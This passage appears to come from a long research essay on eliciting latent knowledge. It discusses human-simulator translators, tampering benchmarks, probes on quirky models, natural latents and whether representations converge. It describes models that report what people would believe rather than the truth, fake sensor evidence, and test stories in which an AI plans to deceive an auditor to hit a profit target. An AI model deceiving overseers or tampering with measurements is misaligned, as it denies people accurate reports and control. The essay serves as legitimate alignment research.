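Complexity is not always such a feature, because the simulator can be simpler than the direct translator. The simulator has to contain an entire human world-model, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the program's terms. But the human world-model has a fixed size, and the definitions get longer as the program's model gets more detailed. Christiano and colleagues give an example in the Game of Life. The program tracks every cell of the grid, while the imagined humans see only how many cells are on in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker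 or move. To locate an object, the direct translator must store its exact pattern of cells, so an object with ten times as many cells needs a description ten times as long. The human rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so the simulator is simpler when the objects are large enough.

A penalty on computation has a better chance of favoring the direct translator. The program has already computed where the diamond is, so the direct translator can look the answer up, while the simulator has to infer what a human would believe after watching the footage. But looking things up in a model with 10 trillion variables may be slow, and human reasoning about the training cases may be quick. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a set of training cases hard enough that the direct translator would need less computation than the simulator.

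They also considered penalising a translator for reading variables that the program computes late. The predicted footage comes last, so a translator that relies on it is suspect. In the example of the thief whose screen later rips, the direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the program has computed that the thief takes the diamond. The simulator has to wait until the program has computed whether the screen will rip, because a human's belief depends on that.

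The breaker replies with a case in which a thief rigs the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A translator can therefore finish earlier than an honest one if it answers "yes" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so.

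A direct translator works for only one program, which suggests another penalty. The translator might check whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which would be meaningless in any other program. The simulator only needs to find the footage, so it works with many programs, and training could penalise it for that. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by storing a description of the program it was trained on and giving nonsense answers for any other. That description can be short if the program is simple. A model of physics in which every atom obeys the same few laws is simple to describe but has an enormous number of variables, so both this penalty and the one on complexity fail for it.

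The last penalty compares answers across many cases. Suppose a thief takes the diamond 99 per cent of the time and the vault stops them the other 1 per cent. Normally, the chance that someone tampers with the camera to make the diamond appear safe is also 1 per cent. Some actions include repeated access to one part of the computer's memory, which people can see but consider harmless. In these cases, the chance of tampering is 49 per cent according to the program's model, but people still think it is 1 per cent.

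With these actions, the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who sees it looking safe thinks a successful defence and tampering are about equally likely explanations. Over many such cases, the simulator reports a safe diamond about 25 per cent of the time and tampering about 25 per cent of the time, but almost never both. Independent events with those frequencies would occur together in about 6 per cent of cases. The two events are in fact independent, and the direct translator reports them that way. A strong negative correlation between reports of two events with no obvious connection would therefore identify the simulator, even if nobody knew the truth in any single case.

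A simulator could learn to adjust its answers until such correlations disappeared. To do this, it would have to find where people's predictions go wrong, which seems to require running the full program many times. But it could find many of the same errors with much less computation by using a model only slightly better than the human one. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and suspect that some consistency check might still make honesty require much less computation than cheating.

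### What a worst-case failure means

The breaker wins by describing one program that could plausibly exist, however unlikely, so none of these counterexamples shows that a translator trained on a real system would become a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues doubted that real programs would represent the world in terms of atoms or strings while people think in terms of objects. They worried more about messy differences between a program's concepts and ours that nobody has good words for. They also thought it possible that language models mostly use human concepts that researchers had yet to locate.

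They use the strict standard because a method that works on today's systems might fail soon after AI surpasses people, when there may be little time to find another. The standard is also quick to apply, since they can reject an idea on paper faster than they can run an experiment. It seems a sensible way to look for a method that people could trust in advance, but a poor way to estimate how often an ordinary method fails. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

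If a powerful AI arrived without warning, the same authors would settle for a weaker solution. They would train many translators with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if any translator reported tampering. They reason that a translator that fails on new cases will most likely fail by reporting what a human would believe, so one report of tampering deserves more trust than many reports that nothing is wrong. This reasoning would no longer hold if training had rewarded any translator for reporting tampering.

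### Tests with fake evidence

Experiments can measure how often training produces the wrong rule. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) represents the vault as a list in a short computer program and the diamond as an item in that list. Lines of code written for a robber and a protector change the list. Three checks then test whether something in it is as shiny as a diamond, whether something is as hard as one, and whether the printed list contains the word "Diamond". In a faked case, the robber might remove the diamond and leave a rock that is just as hard, while other code rewrites the other two checks so that they pass.

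The researchers trained a language model to predict the results of the checks. They had 5,000 trusted examples, in which the checks were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which were fakes. A detector had to tell real diamonds from fakes without seeing a true label for any untrusted example. Four techniques beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues contradict themselves on how well these techniques did. In a summary table the techniques come close to a detector trained on the true labels, but in the main text they fall well short of it.

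A second test used stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit and sometimes plans to deceive the auditor instead. Probes trained only on the trusted stories did worse than guessing, so they tended to rank faked profits above real ones. The best technique looked for signs of tampering by using untrusted cases in which the checks disagreed, since disagreement suggests that someone tried to tamper and partly failed. It was still far from perfect, and would presumably have fewer such cases to learn from if the tampering always succeeded.

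### Quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built the tie between two rules into the experiment. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he would call 24 + 31 = 65 true. They trained 96 quirky models, one for each combination of 8 base models and 12 sets of questions.

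The researchers then fitted probes on Alice's prompts, where the right answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could equally well learn to read either. They can tell which one it has learned by testing it on Bob's prompts, where the two can differ.

Most probes on the middle layers tracked the truth. The researchers measured the chance that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between Bob's answers and the correct ones. When the researchers fitted probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, the best method scored 0.79. A probe fitted to Bob's mistakes scored 0.53 and one fitted to the truth on Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75 per cent of the gap between those two scores.

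In later layers, the probes sometimes copied the model's output instead. That fits the idea behind the penalty on late variables, and Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer where a probe can read the answer nearly as well as at any other. They also tried a detector that learned what activations normally look like on Alice's easy questions. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of up to 0.95, so activations can reveal that something is unusual even without labelled examples of it.

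These results are encouraging, but the rival rule was "what the model will output", not "what a human would believe". The quirk was also added lightly to models that had already learned the subject. When the researchers adjusted all of a model's settings instead of training a small add-on, the best method's recovery on the hard test fell from 76 to 69 per cent. That comparison left out the largest model.

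A probe is too simple to contain a whole human world-model, so it can act as a human simulator only if the network already represents what people would believe. Language models quite likely do represent this, because they learn from human writing.

### Probes that follow something else

Later work came closer to testing this. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave a language model pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. They added a line in which a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Some of the methods they tested used no labels. One of these, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get confident, opposite scores. They also tested a probe trained on labelled comparisons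 of numbers, in the hope that it would carry over to harder questions.

The character's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods find whichever feature stands out most in the activations, and that agreement stands out more than punctuation. In another test, they used the methods to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, and almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

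The search cannot distinguish truth from a character's agreement, because "the character agrees" and "the character disagrees" get opposite scores, just as truth and its negation do. This is a smaller version of the human simulator's problem, except that the belief belongs to someone in the prompt rather than to the person labelling the cases.

Tampering is also likely to be rare, which makes detectors harder to train. The researchers trained detectors of malicious computer commands on data that was 99 or 100 per cent safe. Only the probe from number comparisons scored above 0.75 on the same scale as before, with 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable settings of a network) and 0.67 on one with 8 billion. Combining many probes helped somewhat, but not reliably. Those combinations weighted the probes by agreement or by their accuracy on easy questions, so they don't test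 the proposal to act whenever a single probe raises an alarm.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) adds a reason to distrust good results. Language models wrote conclusions from given premises, and probes on their activations seemed to predict which conclusions were correct. But a baseline that used only ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, did about as well, scoring 0.870 against 0.856 for the probes. Most of the models' failures were fragments, which anyone could recognize by reading the text.

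The labels were part of the problem, because the first set counted a conclusion as correct if it shared enough keywords with the expected one. Keyword overlap depends partly on how the text looks, so a probe that tracked appearance could predict the labels without detecting correctness. When AI judges assessed the conclusions properly, the share that was strictly correct fell from 15.7 to 5.5 per cent, and the visible features beat the probes by 12 to 13 points on a model with 4 billion parameters. The activations may still have contained knowledge that was missing from the text, but the experiment couldn't show it. Testing whether a translator responds to more than appearance requires cases where the appearance is misleading.

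### Asking for a better judge

Another response to the human simulator is to accept that training produces a simulation of some judge, and afterwards to ask the model to simulate a better one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) puts a description of the judge into every training prompt. After training, the prompt describes a judge who is harder to fool than any described during training. The method works on the model's output and does not read internal states, but its motivation is the same problem.

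In their clearest experiment, a model had to decide whether a user's one-digit sum was correct. When the sum was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing with the user, depending on the judge's suggestibility, which the prompt described. The researchers then tested the models with a judge who wasn't suggestible at all. The models agreed with wrong sums 21.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 per cent for models trained without the descriptions. In three of the nine training runs, the model failed to learn the distinction.

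In a second experiment, on political even-handedness, models trained on slanted articles scored 64.8 per cent with the descriptions and 49.8 per cent without. The original model scored 82.0 per cent before this training, so the descriptions prevented part of the drop caused by the slanted articles.

The arithmetic test is easier than it first appears because the training data included judges who rewarded honesty. Whenever agreement earned less than 1 point, the truthful answer scored higher, and the model only had to continue that pattern. In the vault's hard cases, no judge available during training can tell a real diamond from a perfect fake. A model told to satisfy a judge who can't be fooled might report what its own world-model represents, or it might simulate a very careful person watching the video. Nothing in the training data would favour the first over the second.

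## When two conceptual schemes share translatable concepts

A direct translator's correspondence map c can translate a concept correctly only if the program's own variables determine whether the concept applies. Between people, this condition normally seems to hold. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before they hear the word. Unlike Quine's linguist, children apparently don't have to consider undetached rabbit parts. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one mind can be sure that another has the variables needed to express its concept, while knowing very little about the other's conceptual scheme.

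### The theorem

Alice and Bob are ideal reasoners who observe the same data, which they split into two parts, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of every combination of the two. Each explains the data with a latent, a variable they infer rather than observe. Alice's latent is *A* and Bob's is *B*, and the two may have nothing obvious in common. Alice wants a guarantee that *A* is a function of *B*, so that anyone who knows the value of *B* could work out the value of *A*.

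The theorem uses two conditions. A latent satisfies mediation if the two parts of the data are independent once its value is known. For Bob's latent, this means

P(X₁, X₂ | *B*) = P(X₁ | *B*) × P(X₂ | *B*).

A latent satisfies redundancy if each part of the data fixes its value without help from the other. For Alice's latent, this means that there are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ such that

*A* = *f*₁(X₁) = *f*₂(X₂).

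A natural latent satisfies both conditions. An example is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container. Measuring either of two well-separated regions gives the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in the other.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both latents satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice's guarantee then holds for every latent Bob might use if and only if *A* also satisfies redundancy.

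Redundancy is enough because fixing the value of Bob's latent, *B*, makes X₁ and X₂ independent, and therefore makes *f*₁(X₁) and *f*₂(X₂) independent too. Both equal *A*, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. Each value of *B* therefore goes with a single value of *A*, which makes *A* a function of *B*. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post on the same research, compares Bob's latent to a pipe between X₁ and X₂. Any information the two ends share must have come through the pipe, so anything that can be read at both ends can also be read in the pipe.

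Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob can use X₁ as his latent. This satisfies mediation trivially, since once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's guarantee holds for this choice only if *A* is a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so *A* must be a function of X₂ as well.

The first half of the proof doesn't use the assumption that Alice's latent satisfies mediation. The assumption excludes empty cases, as a commenter noted under *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*, the forum version of the paper. For example, it rules out a "latent" that always has the same value, which is a function of everything but explains nothing.

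Suppose Alice is a person and Bob is a program. Then *A* is a human concept, and the function from *B* to *A* is one piece of the map c. The redundancy condition applies to the human concept, which people can examine, and the program can use any scheme that accounts for the connection between the two parts of the data. The theorem proves only that the function exists, so someone still has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell describe working out which words refer to which latents as the hard part.

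### A thousand coin flips

Suppose the data are 1,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias, split into two halves of 500. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.7, the share of heads in each half typically differs from 0.7 by about √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 0.02. One half might contain 347 heads and the other 355, which gives estimates of 0.694 and 0.710. We can therefore estimate the bias fairly well from either half, so the bias approximately satisfies redundancy. It satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known.

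Suppose Bob has no concept of bias and describes the coin by its centre of mass and the way a machine flips it. If his description accounts for everything the two halves have in common, it must approximately determine the bias.

Other variables that summarise the same flips fail one or both conditions.

| Variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | exact | approximate |
| Whether heads are in the majority | fails | approximate |
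| The full record of the first 500 flips | exact | fails |
| The exact number of heads in all 1,000 flips | fails | fails |

Someone who knows only that most flips were heads can't tell a bias of 0.55 from one of 0.95. Learning that the first half had 470 heads would still change what they expect from the second half, so mediation fails. The full record of the first half contains too much information, since nobody could reconstruct those 500 flips from the other 500.

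The last row is surprising, because the number of heads divided by 1,000 nearly equals the bias. But knowing the exact total makes the two halves depend on each other. If the total is 702 and the first half had 347 heads, the second half must have had 355. Neither half reveals the total on its own, either. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives a similar example with a die and says that most of the subtle mistakes in using natural latents come from such low-order digits.

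The amount of data matters too. With one flip in each part, no variable does well, because one flip is far too little to identify the bias. If every bias is equally likely at first, seeing one head raises the probability of heads on the next flip only from 1/2 to 2/3.

The theorem allows for these imperfections by measuring errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If Bob's latent has mediation error ε₁ and Alice's has redundancy error ε₂, knowing *B* leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about *A*. Wentworth and Lorell calculated this bound for two batches of 1,000 flips, with the majority result as Alice's latent and the bias as Bob's. Knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, nearly all of it from coins with a bias close to 0.5. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty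 about the majority.

### How close the conditions can come

Approximation is unavoidable here. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) gives an example in which Alice and Bob see the same random bit, except that a fresh coin toss replaces Bob's copy 1 per cent of the time. Their observations still share 0.955 bits of information. But they can no longer each compute any informative variable from their own observation and be certain that their answers match, so an exact natural latent no longer exists.

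Its sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), calculates how small the errors can be. For example, Alice sees one long run of rolls of a biased die, and Bob sees another of the same length. Bob's run would double Alice's sample and so halve the variance of her estimate, which would give her half a bit of information about the bias. Longer runs make both estimates more precise, but they don't eliminate this half bit.

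For most purposes the missing half bit is harmless, since it concerns digits that nobody needs. The coin estimates of 0.694 and 0.710 both round to 0.7, so rounding improves redundancy, but it also weakens mediation. A coin with a rounded bias of 0.7 may have a true bias anywhere from 0.65 to 0.75. A high count in one half suggests that the true bias is near the top of this range, which makes a high count in the other half more likely. For two normally distributed measurements that nearly coincide, the best compromise still leaves both errors at about a fifth of a bit. An error of that size would hardly matter for the coin, but it could matter a great deal for a yes-or-no question such as whether the diamond is in the vault.

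### When the program predicts better

The premise that Alice and Bob agree on all the probabilities is the hardest to satisfy, because people want to inspect programs that predict better than they do. In the earlier SmartVault example, a person who had watched the footage gave the diamond a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe, and the program gave it 4 per cent. The two would also predict different footage if a guard were about to open the display case, so the theorem doesn't cover their disagreement. The theorem can still cover observations they agree on, such as footage of an ordinary day, since Wentworth and Lorell don't require agreement about everything.

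A version of the theorem for approximate agreement would be much more useful. A commenter on the forum version said it would imply a mapping between human concepts and those of a far more intelligent reasoner, wherever that reasoner predicts only slightly better than people do. The researchers replied that the theorem isn't always robust when agreement is approximate, but they mentioned a version that is. It is based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which favours hypotheses that short programs can express.

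*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post from the same line of research, contains the counterexample. A channel carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. The KL divergence between their distributions, the standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is only about 50 bits, because 50 bits of evidence would convert either of them to the other's view.

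For Alice, the message is a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the two ends of the channel have nothing in common to explain, so a constant is a natural latent to the same precision. Alice's latent carries a million bits and Bob's carries none, so no function could recover hers from his, even if the errors were smaller.

Some commenters doubted that this is a defect. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can make neuroscientists switch theories of the brain, so a small amount of evidence can rightly change a whole conceptual scheme. Another thought that a language model's training data and a person's experience are unlikely to differ in the way Alice's and Bob's views do. These replies seem right about ordinary cases. Alice and Bob expect completely different outputs, and a single transmission would show which of them is wrong, so 50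 bits is a poor measure of how closely they agree.

The SmartVault looks like the counterexample, though. The camera is a channel from the room to the screen, and the person assumes it copies what is there. When the program predicts tampering, it treats the picture as unrelated to the diamond. The analogy isn't complete, because to predict other things, such as what a guard will find, the program may still need a variable for the diamond.

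The post on tiny mixtures also considers repairs. One is to construct each agent's latent by a standard recipe, which redraws each part of the data at random given the other parts. In the channel example, the resulting latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits, on average, on what each value implies about the data. An addition to the post proves a similar result in general, though the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows, and the post calls it "mediocre".

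Another approach is to look for latents that stay natural across models that assign different probabilities. According to *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, if a latent is natural for a weighted average of several models and stays natural when the weights change, it is approximately natural for each model separately. The example is a weighted average of models that predict share prices, with "market conditions" as the latent. If one of the models returned random prices, the latent would fail the test as soon as that model got more weight. Similarly, a concept that passes the test for a weighted average of a human model and a program's model should be usable in both, even if they assign different probabilities. But the test requires access to the program's probabilities, and it fails in cases like the million-bit channel.

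The redundancy condition creates a further difficulty for the vault. A commenter on the forum version observed that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings don't determine. Let X₁ and X₂ be the footage from two cameras. If a thief may have faked both, neither recording establishes whether the diamond is in the vault, though each establishes whether it *appears* to be there. "The diamond appears to be there" therefore satisfies redundancy, and the theorem guarantees a translation for it, but this is roughly the concept that a human simulator reports. The theorem would cover the diamond itself only if two sets of observations each revealed its absence, such as a later inspection by a jeweller and a record of every gem offered for sale, and if the person and the program agreed on the probabilities of those observations.

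### Whether trained networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that many kinds of minds will use natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information needed to explain how the parts of the data are connected, so it suits a predictor with limited capacity. It also contains all the information that every part repeats, so it suits a system that can't rely on any one input. This is an argument from plausibility, and the theorem concerns ideal reasoners, so evidence about real networks has to come from comparing them. Someone replying in the forum discussion warned that anyone applying the mathematics directly to language models is probably very confused.

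In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that as networks become more capable, their internal states converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and found that the two kinds of model had more similar internal states when the models were more capable.

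Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure of this likeness. For each image, researchers find the 10 other images whose activations in the vision model are closest. They then find the 10 captions closest to that image's caption in the language model, and count how many belong to the same 10 images. With 1,024 image-caption pairs, two unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent of neighbours by chance. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure. Researchers tabulate how similar a network's activations are for every pair of inputs, then score how well two networks' tables match, from 0 to 1.

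*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Activations with more dimensions raise the CKA similarity score even for unrelated networks. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs, any of which could score high by chance.

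To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and recomputed the scores each time. They chose a high threshold τ that the shuffled scores rarely exceeded, and replaced each real score *s* with (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if *s* was below τ. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. These correlations measure how closely similarity tracks capability, not what share of their neighbours the models have in common.

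Gröger and colleagues also found that models' representations increasingly match in which inputs are close together, but not in how close those inputs are. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, the weaker claim that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. They found the same pattern when comparing language models with large enough networks trained on video.

The loss of global convergence may be partly an effect of the correction. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that the chance level of CKA differs between layers, and that the layers with the highest chance level can largely determine τ. For example, if a small pair of models scores 0.40 with a τ of 0.10, and a larger pair scores 0.50 with a τ of 0.30, their corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.29. The larger pair now looks less similar, even if its best match came from layers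 with a low chance level. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

The local result is also hard to interpret because it depends on how many inputs researchers compare. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke et al., 2026), which Shi and colleagues discuss, found that neighbour overlap falls sharply on much larger test sets. An input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among a million inputs than among 1,024, so overlap in the larger set requires agreement about finer distinctions. The overlap stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the test set. Networks thus seem to agree more on broad groupings than on fine ones.

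*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that there is also global agreement if one considers relations and ignores distances. It compares the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one tree. But when Shi and colleagues examined the links shared by vision and language models, about 88 per cent joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one.

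A low global score would not rule out translation. Shi and colleagues analyse a simple network that compresses its input in one linear step and rebuilds it in a second. Training determines the network's internal states only up to a reversible linear transformation, because the second step can undo any such transformation made in the first. Two training runs on the same data can therefore have a CKA score below 1 even though a single matrix converts the states of one network into those of the other. Someone who knew that matrix could reuse a translator built for the first network on the second.

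### From shared neighbours to human concepts

Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence about human concepts than it may seem, because the networks in these studies learned from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write. According to Gröger and colleagues, researchers usually attribute the convergence to shared training data, scale and training objectives. If the shared data is the main cause, the results are encouraging for current language models, which have to use many human distinctions to predict human writing, but much less so for a program that learns mainly from sensor readings or its own trial and error.

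Even networks that learn from the same human data could converge on something other than our concepts. Two vision models might both group photographs by the kind of camera that took them, which would raise their neighbour overlap even though nobody had that grouping in mind. *The Concept of Representation in ML* makes the related objection that similar internal states may reflect shared spurious correlations, and that a similarity score doesn't establish what the states are about.

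Comparing networks directly with people would be better, but such comparisons have the same measurement problems. Gröger and colleagues cite Soni and colleagues, who found that the choice of similarity measure greatly changed which networks seemed to match the brain best. They also cite a warning from Schaeffer and colleagues that fitting brain data with many dimensions can inflate the apparent match.

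The existing tests are also too coarse for the distinctions that matter most to an inspector. Photographs of a diamond and a perfect fake look the same, and people would give them the same caption. If a vision model and a language model both treated the two as close neighbours, their overlap score would rise, even if neither could represent the difference.

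## Concepts a program may use and humans lack

A program's variables may determine every human concept that an inspector asks about and also encode distinctions that no human concept captures. The correspondence map would then give the same translation to states that the program treats differently, so its translations would be true but incomplete. How much an inspector can do about this depends on why humans lack the concept.

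### From named concepts to ungraspable ones

The easiest concepts to translate are those that people already have names for. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives king safety as an example of a concept researchers have found in chess programs.

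People also have concepts they have not named. They scrolled anxiously through bad news before anyone called it doomscrolling. English speakers recognise the warm, sociable cosiness that the Dutch call *gezelligheid*, but have no single word for it. A translator can express such a concept in a phrase.

People could learn other concepts that they now lack. In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised top players with move 37 of its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a general concept lay behind the move, and that people have yet to work it out. If so, a strong player might learn it from enough examples. A beginner probably couldn't, so whether a concept is learnable depends partly on the learner.

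Researchers have only thought experiments for concepts that nobody could grasp. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems can't prove. People have no answer, though they can easily say what lies between love and hate. If a network represents both love and the theorem as lists of numbers, the average of the two lists is a state exactly halfway between them. Any two such lists have an average, so this alone doesn't show that the state has a role in the network. But suppose researchers moved the network's state gradually from love to the theorem, and its writing about relationships turned first to consistency and limits, then to self-reference, in the same way every time. The states in between would then have a definite role in the network, and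 people might have no concept for any of them.

A concept would not be impossible for humans to understand just because it was new to them. Nobody has seen a mermaid, but anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand what a mermaid is.

Another of their examples is an internal feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids the expected ending, a legal exception that changes how a rule reads, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the network might group them by something more specific. This example is more realistic than the first and less alien, since someone who studied enough cases might work out the missing detail. In practice, it is hard to tell whether people can't grasp a concept or just haven't grasped it yet.

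### Finding a representation without knowing its meaning

Pierucci and colleagues argue that a language model may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists, and they call these xeno-representations. Their argument depends on the difference between identifying a representation and interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it, recognise it when it recurs and change it with repeatable effects. They have interpreted it when they can say in human terms what it represents. In terms of vehicles and content, identification finds the vehicle and its role in the program, and interpretation supplies the content.

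Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that becomes active in many unrelated prompts. They strengthen it, remove it, and record how the output changes. They also push the activations equally far in random directions, because any large disturbance might change the output. They repeat the test on new data to rule out luck. If the effects persist, the researchers can label the direction "direction 4,071" and predict how it will affect the output, even if they don't know what it means.

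This separation seems right, and it explains how we could have evidence for a concept that nobody can state. Pierucci and colleagues look for structures that are stable, affect the model's behaviour, and are hard to label. They acknowledge that a clear causal role doesn't prove that a representation is alien, because someone may later find an ordinary interpretation.

A direction can also be hard to label because it mixes familiar concepts. One that mixed "Texas" with "past tense" would recur and have repeatable effects, but no single label would fit it. Researchers would have to rule out such mixtures before concluding that a human concept is missing. Finding the same structure with several independent methods would help, and Pierucci and colleagues count such agreement in a candidate's favour.

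Pierucci and colleagues argue that even if networks can represent a great deal, researchers keep finding familiar concepts because they use methods designed to look for them. Fitting a probe requires examples that a person has already labelled, and researchers often judge even label-free methods by whether people can name the results. The familiar findings are therefore weak evidence that networks contain nothing else. But a biased search doesn't show that networks contain alien concepts, and Pierucci and colleagues expect the concepts in models trained on human text to overlap heavily with human ones.

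Programs that learn from unfamiliar sensors may be better places to look for concepts that humans lack. An electronic nose, for example, records how an array of gas sensors responds over time. A network trained on those recordings could reliably separate smells that people have never distinguished.

### Counting properties and descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically, from five premises, that a network has more possible internal distinctions than people could ever describe.

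1. At a given point in its computation, a network's state is a list of numbers. The set of all possible states, Z, is infinite if those numbers can take any value.
2. A property of states is any subset of Z. "The model is representing Paris", for instance, is the set of states in which it does so.
3. Every human description is a finite string of symbols, whether in words, mathematics or computer code. Such strings are countable, meaning that they could all go in one numbered list.
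4. Each description picks out at most one property, so the properties that people can describe are countable too.
5. By Cantor's theorem, a set always has more subsets than members. The subsets of an infinite set are therefore uncountable.

It follows that some properties of the network's states have no finite description.

The argument is valid, but real networks store numbers with limited precision, so Z is finite and the first premise is false of them. Pierucci and colleagues accept this. If there are *N* possible states, there are 2^*N* properties, and anyone could in principle describe each property by listing the states that have it. The remaining gap is one of complexity. A state of just two numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, and a list marking which values have a given property takes up about half a gigabyte. For more than 99.9 per cent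 of these properties, even the shortest description in bits is at most ten bits shorter than the full list.

However, almost all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that are of no use to any program. The navigation program in the parked car also stores two numbers. If it stores each in 16 bits, it has just as many properties, but it contains no alien concepts because it uses the numbers only as distances. We therefore can't tell from the number of possible properties whether a program uses one that we lack.

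A trained network can use only the distinctions it computes, and each of those has a finite description. Under the third premise, computer code counts as a description, so the file of the network's parameters, together with a rule for reading off the distinction, is a description of it. For a model with 4 billion 16-bit parameters, that file is about 8 gigabytes. Any property that has no description is therefore one the network doesn't compute.

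Pierucci and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They say that experiments must determine which properties trained networks use. But the counting argument then contributes little, because the serious worry is whether people can understand those properties. Nobody can grasp a distinction by reading 8 gigabytes of settings. Some of the distinctions a network uses may have no description much shorter than that, and counting gives no estimate of how many.

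### Davidson's objection

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argues that we could never have grounds for attributing a wholly alien conceptual scheme to anyone. He treats a conceptual scheme as a set of languages that translate into one another, so a wholly alien scheme would be a language that we couldn't translate at all. Davidson thinks that any evidence that we can't interpret some activity is also evidence that it isn't speech, but he wants an argument for this claim.

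He considers two ways of recognising a scheme without translating it. One is to say that a scheme organises the world. But organising something means arranging its parts, as one organises a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it. A language that arranged the same objects as ours would already have much in common with ours.

A conceptual scheme can also be described as fitting the evidence of experience. According to Davidson, a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". But he argues that we don't understand truth in a language independently of translation. For example, a theory of truth for German should imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and we have to translate the German sentence to write the second half of that statement.

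Intermediaries don't help either. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian says he can translate Plutonian, which we can't. Davidson asks how we know that the Saturnian is translating. The same question would arise if one program reported that it understood another's concepts but couldn't explain them to us.

Davidson argues that we can't work out what speakers mean without knowing a good deal about what they believe, and we can't discover their beliefs without understanding their words. To get started, we have to assume that they are right about most things by our own standards. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) adds that an interpreter finds out what an utterance is about by looking for something in the shared surroundings that both people respond to. Anyone we can interpret will therefore agree with us about a great deal.

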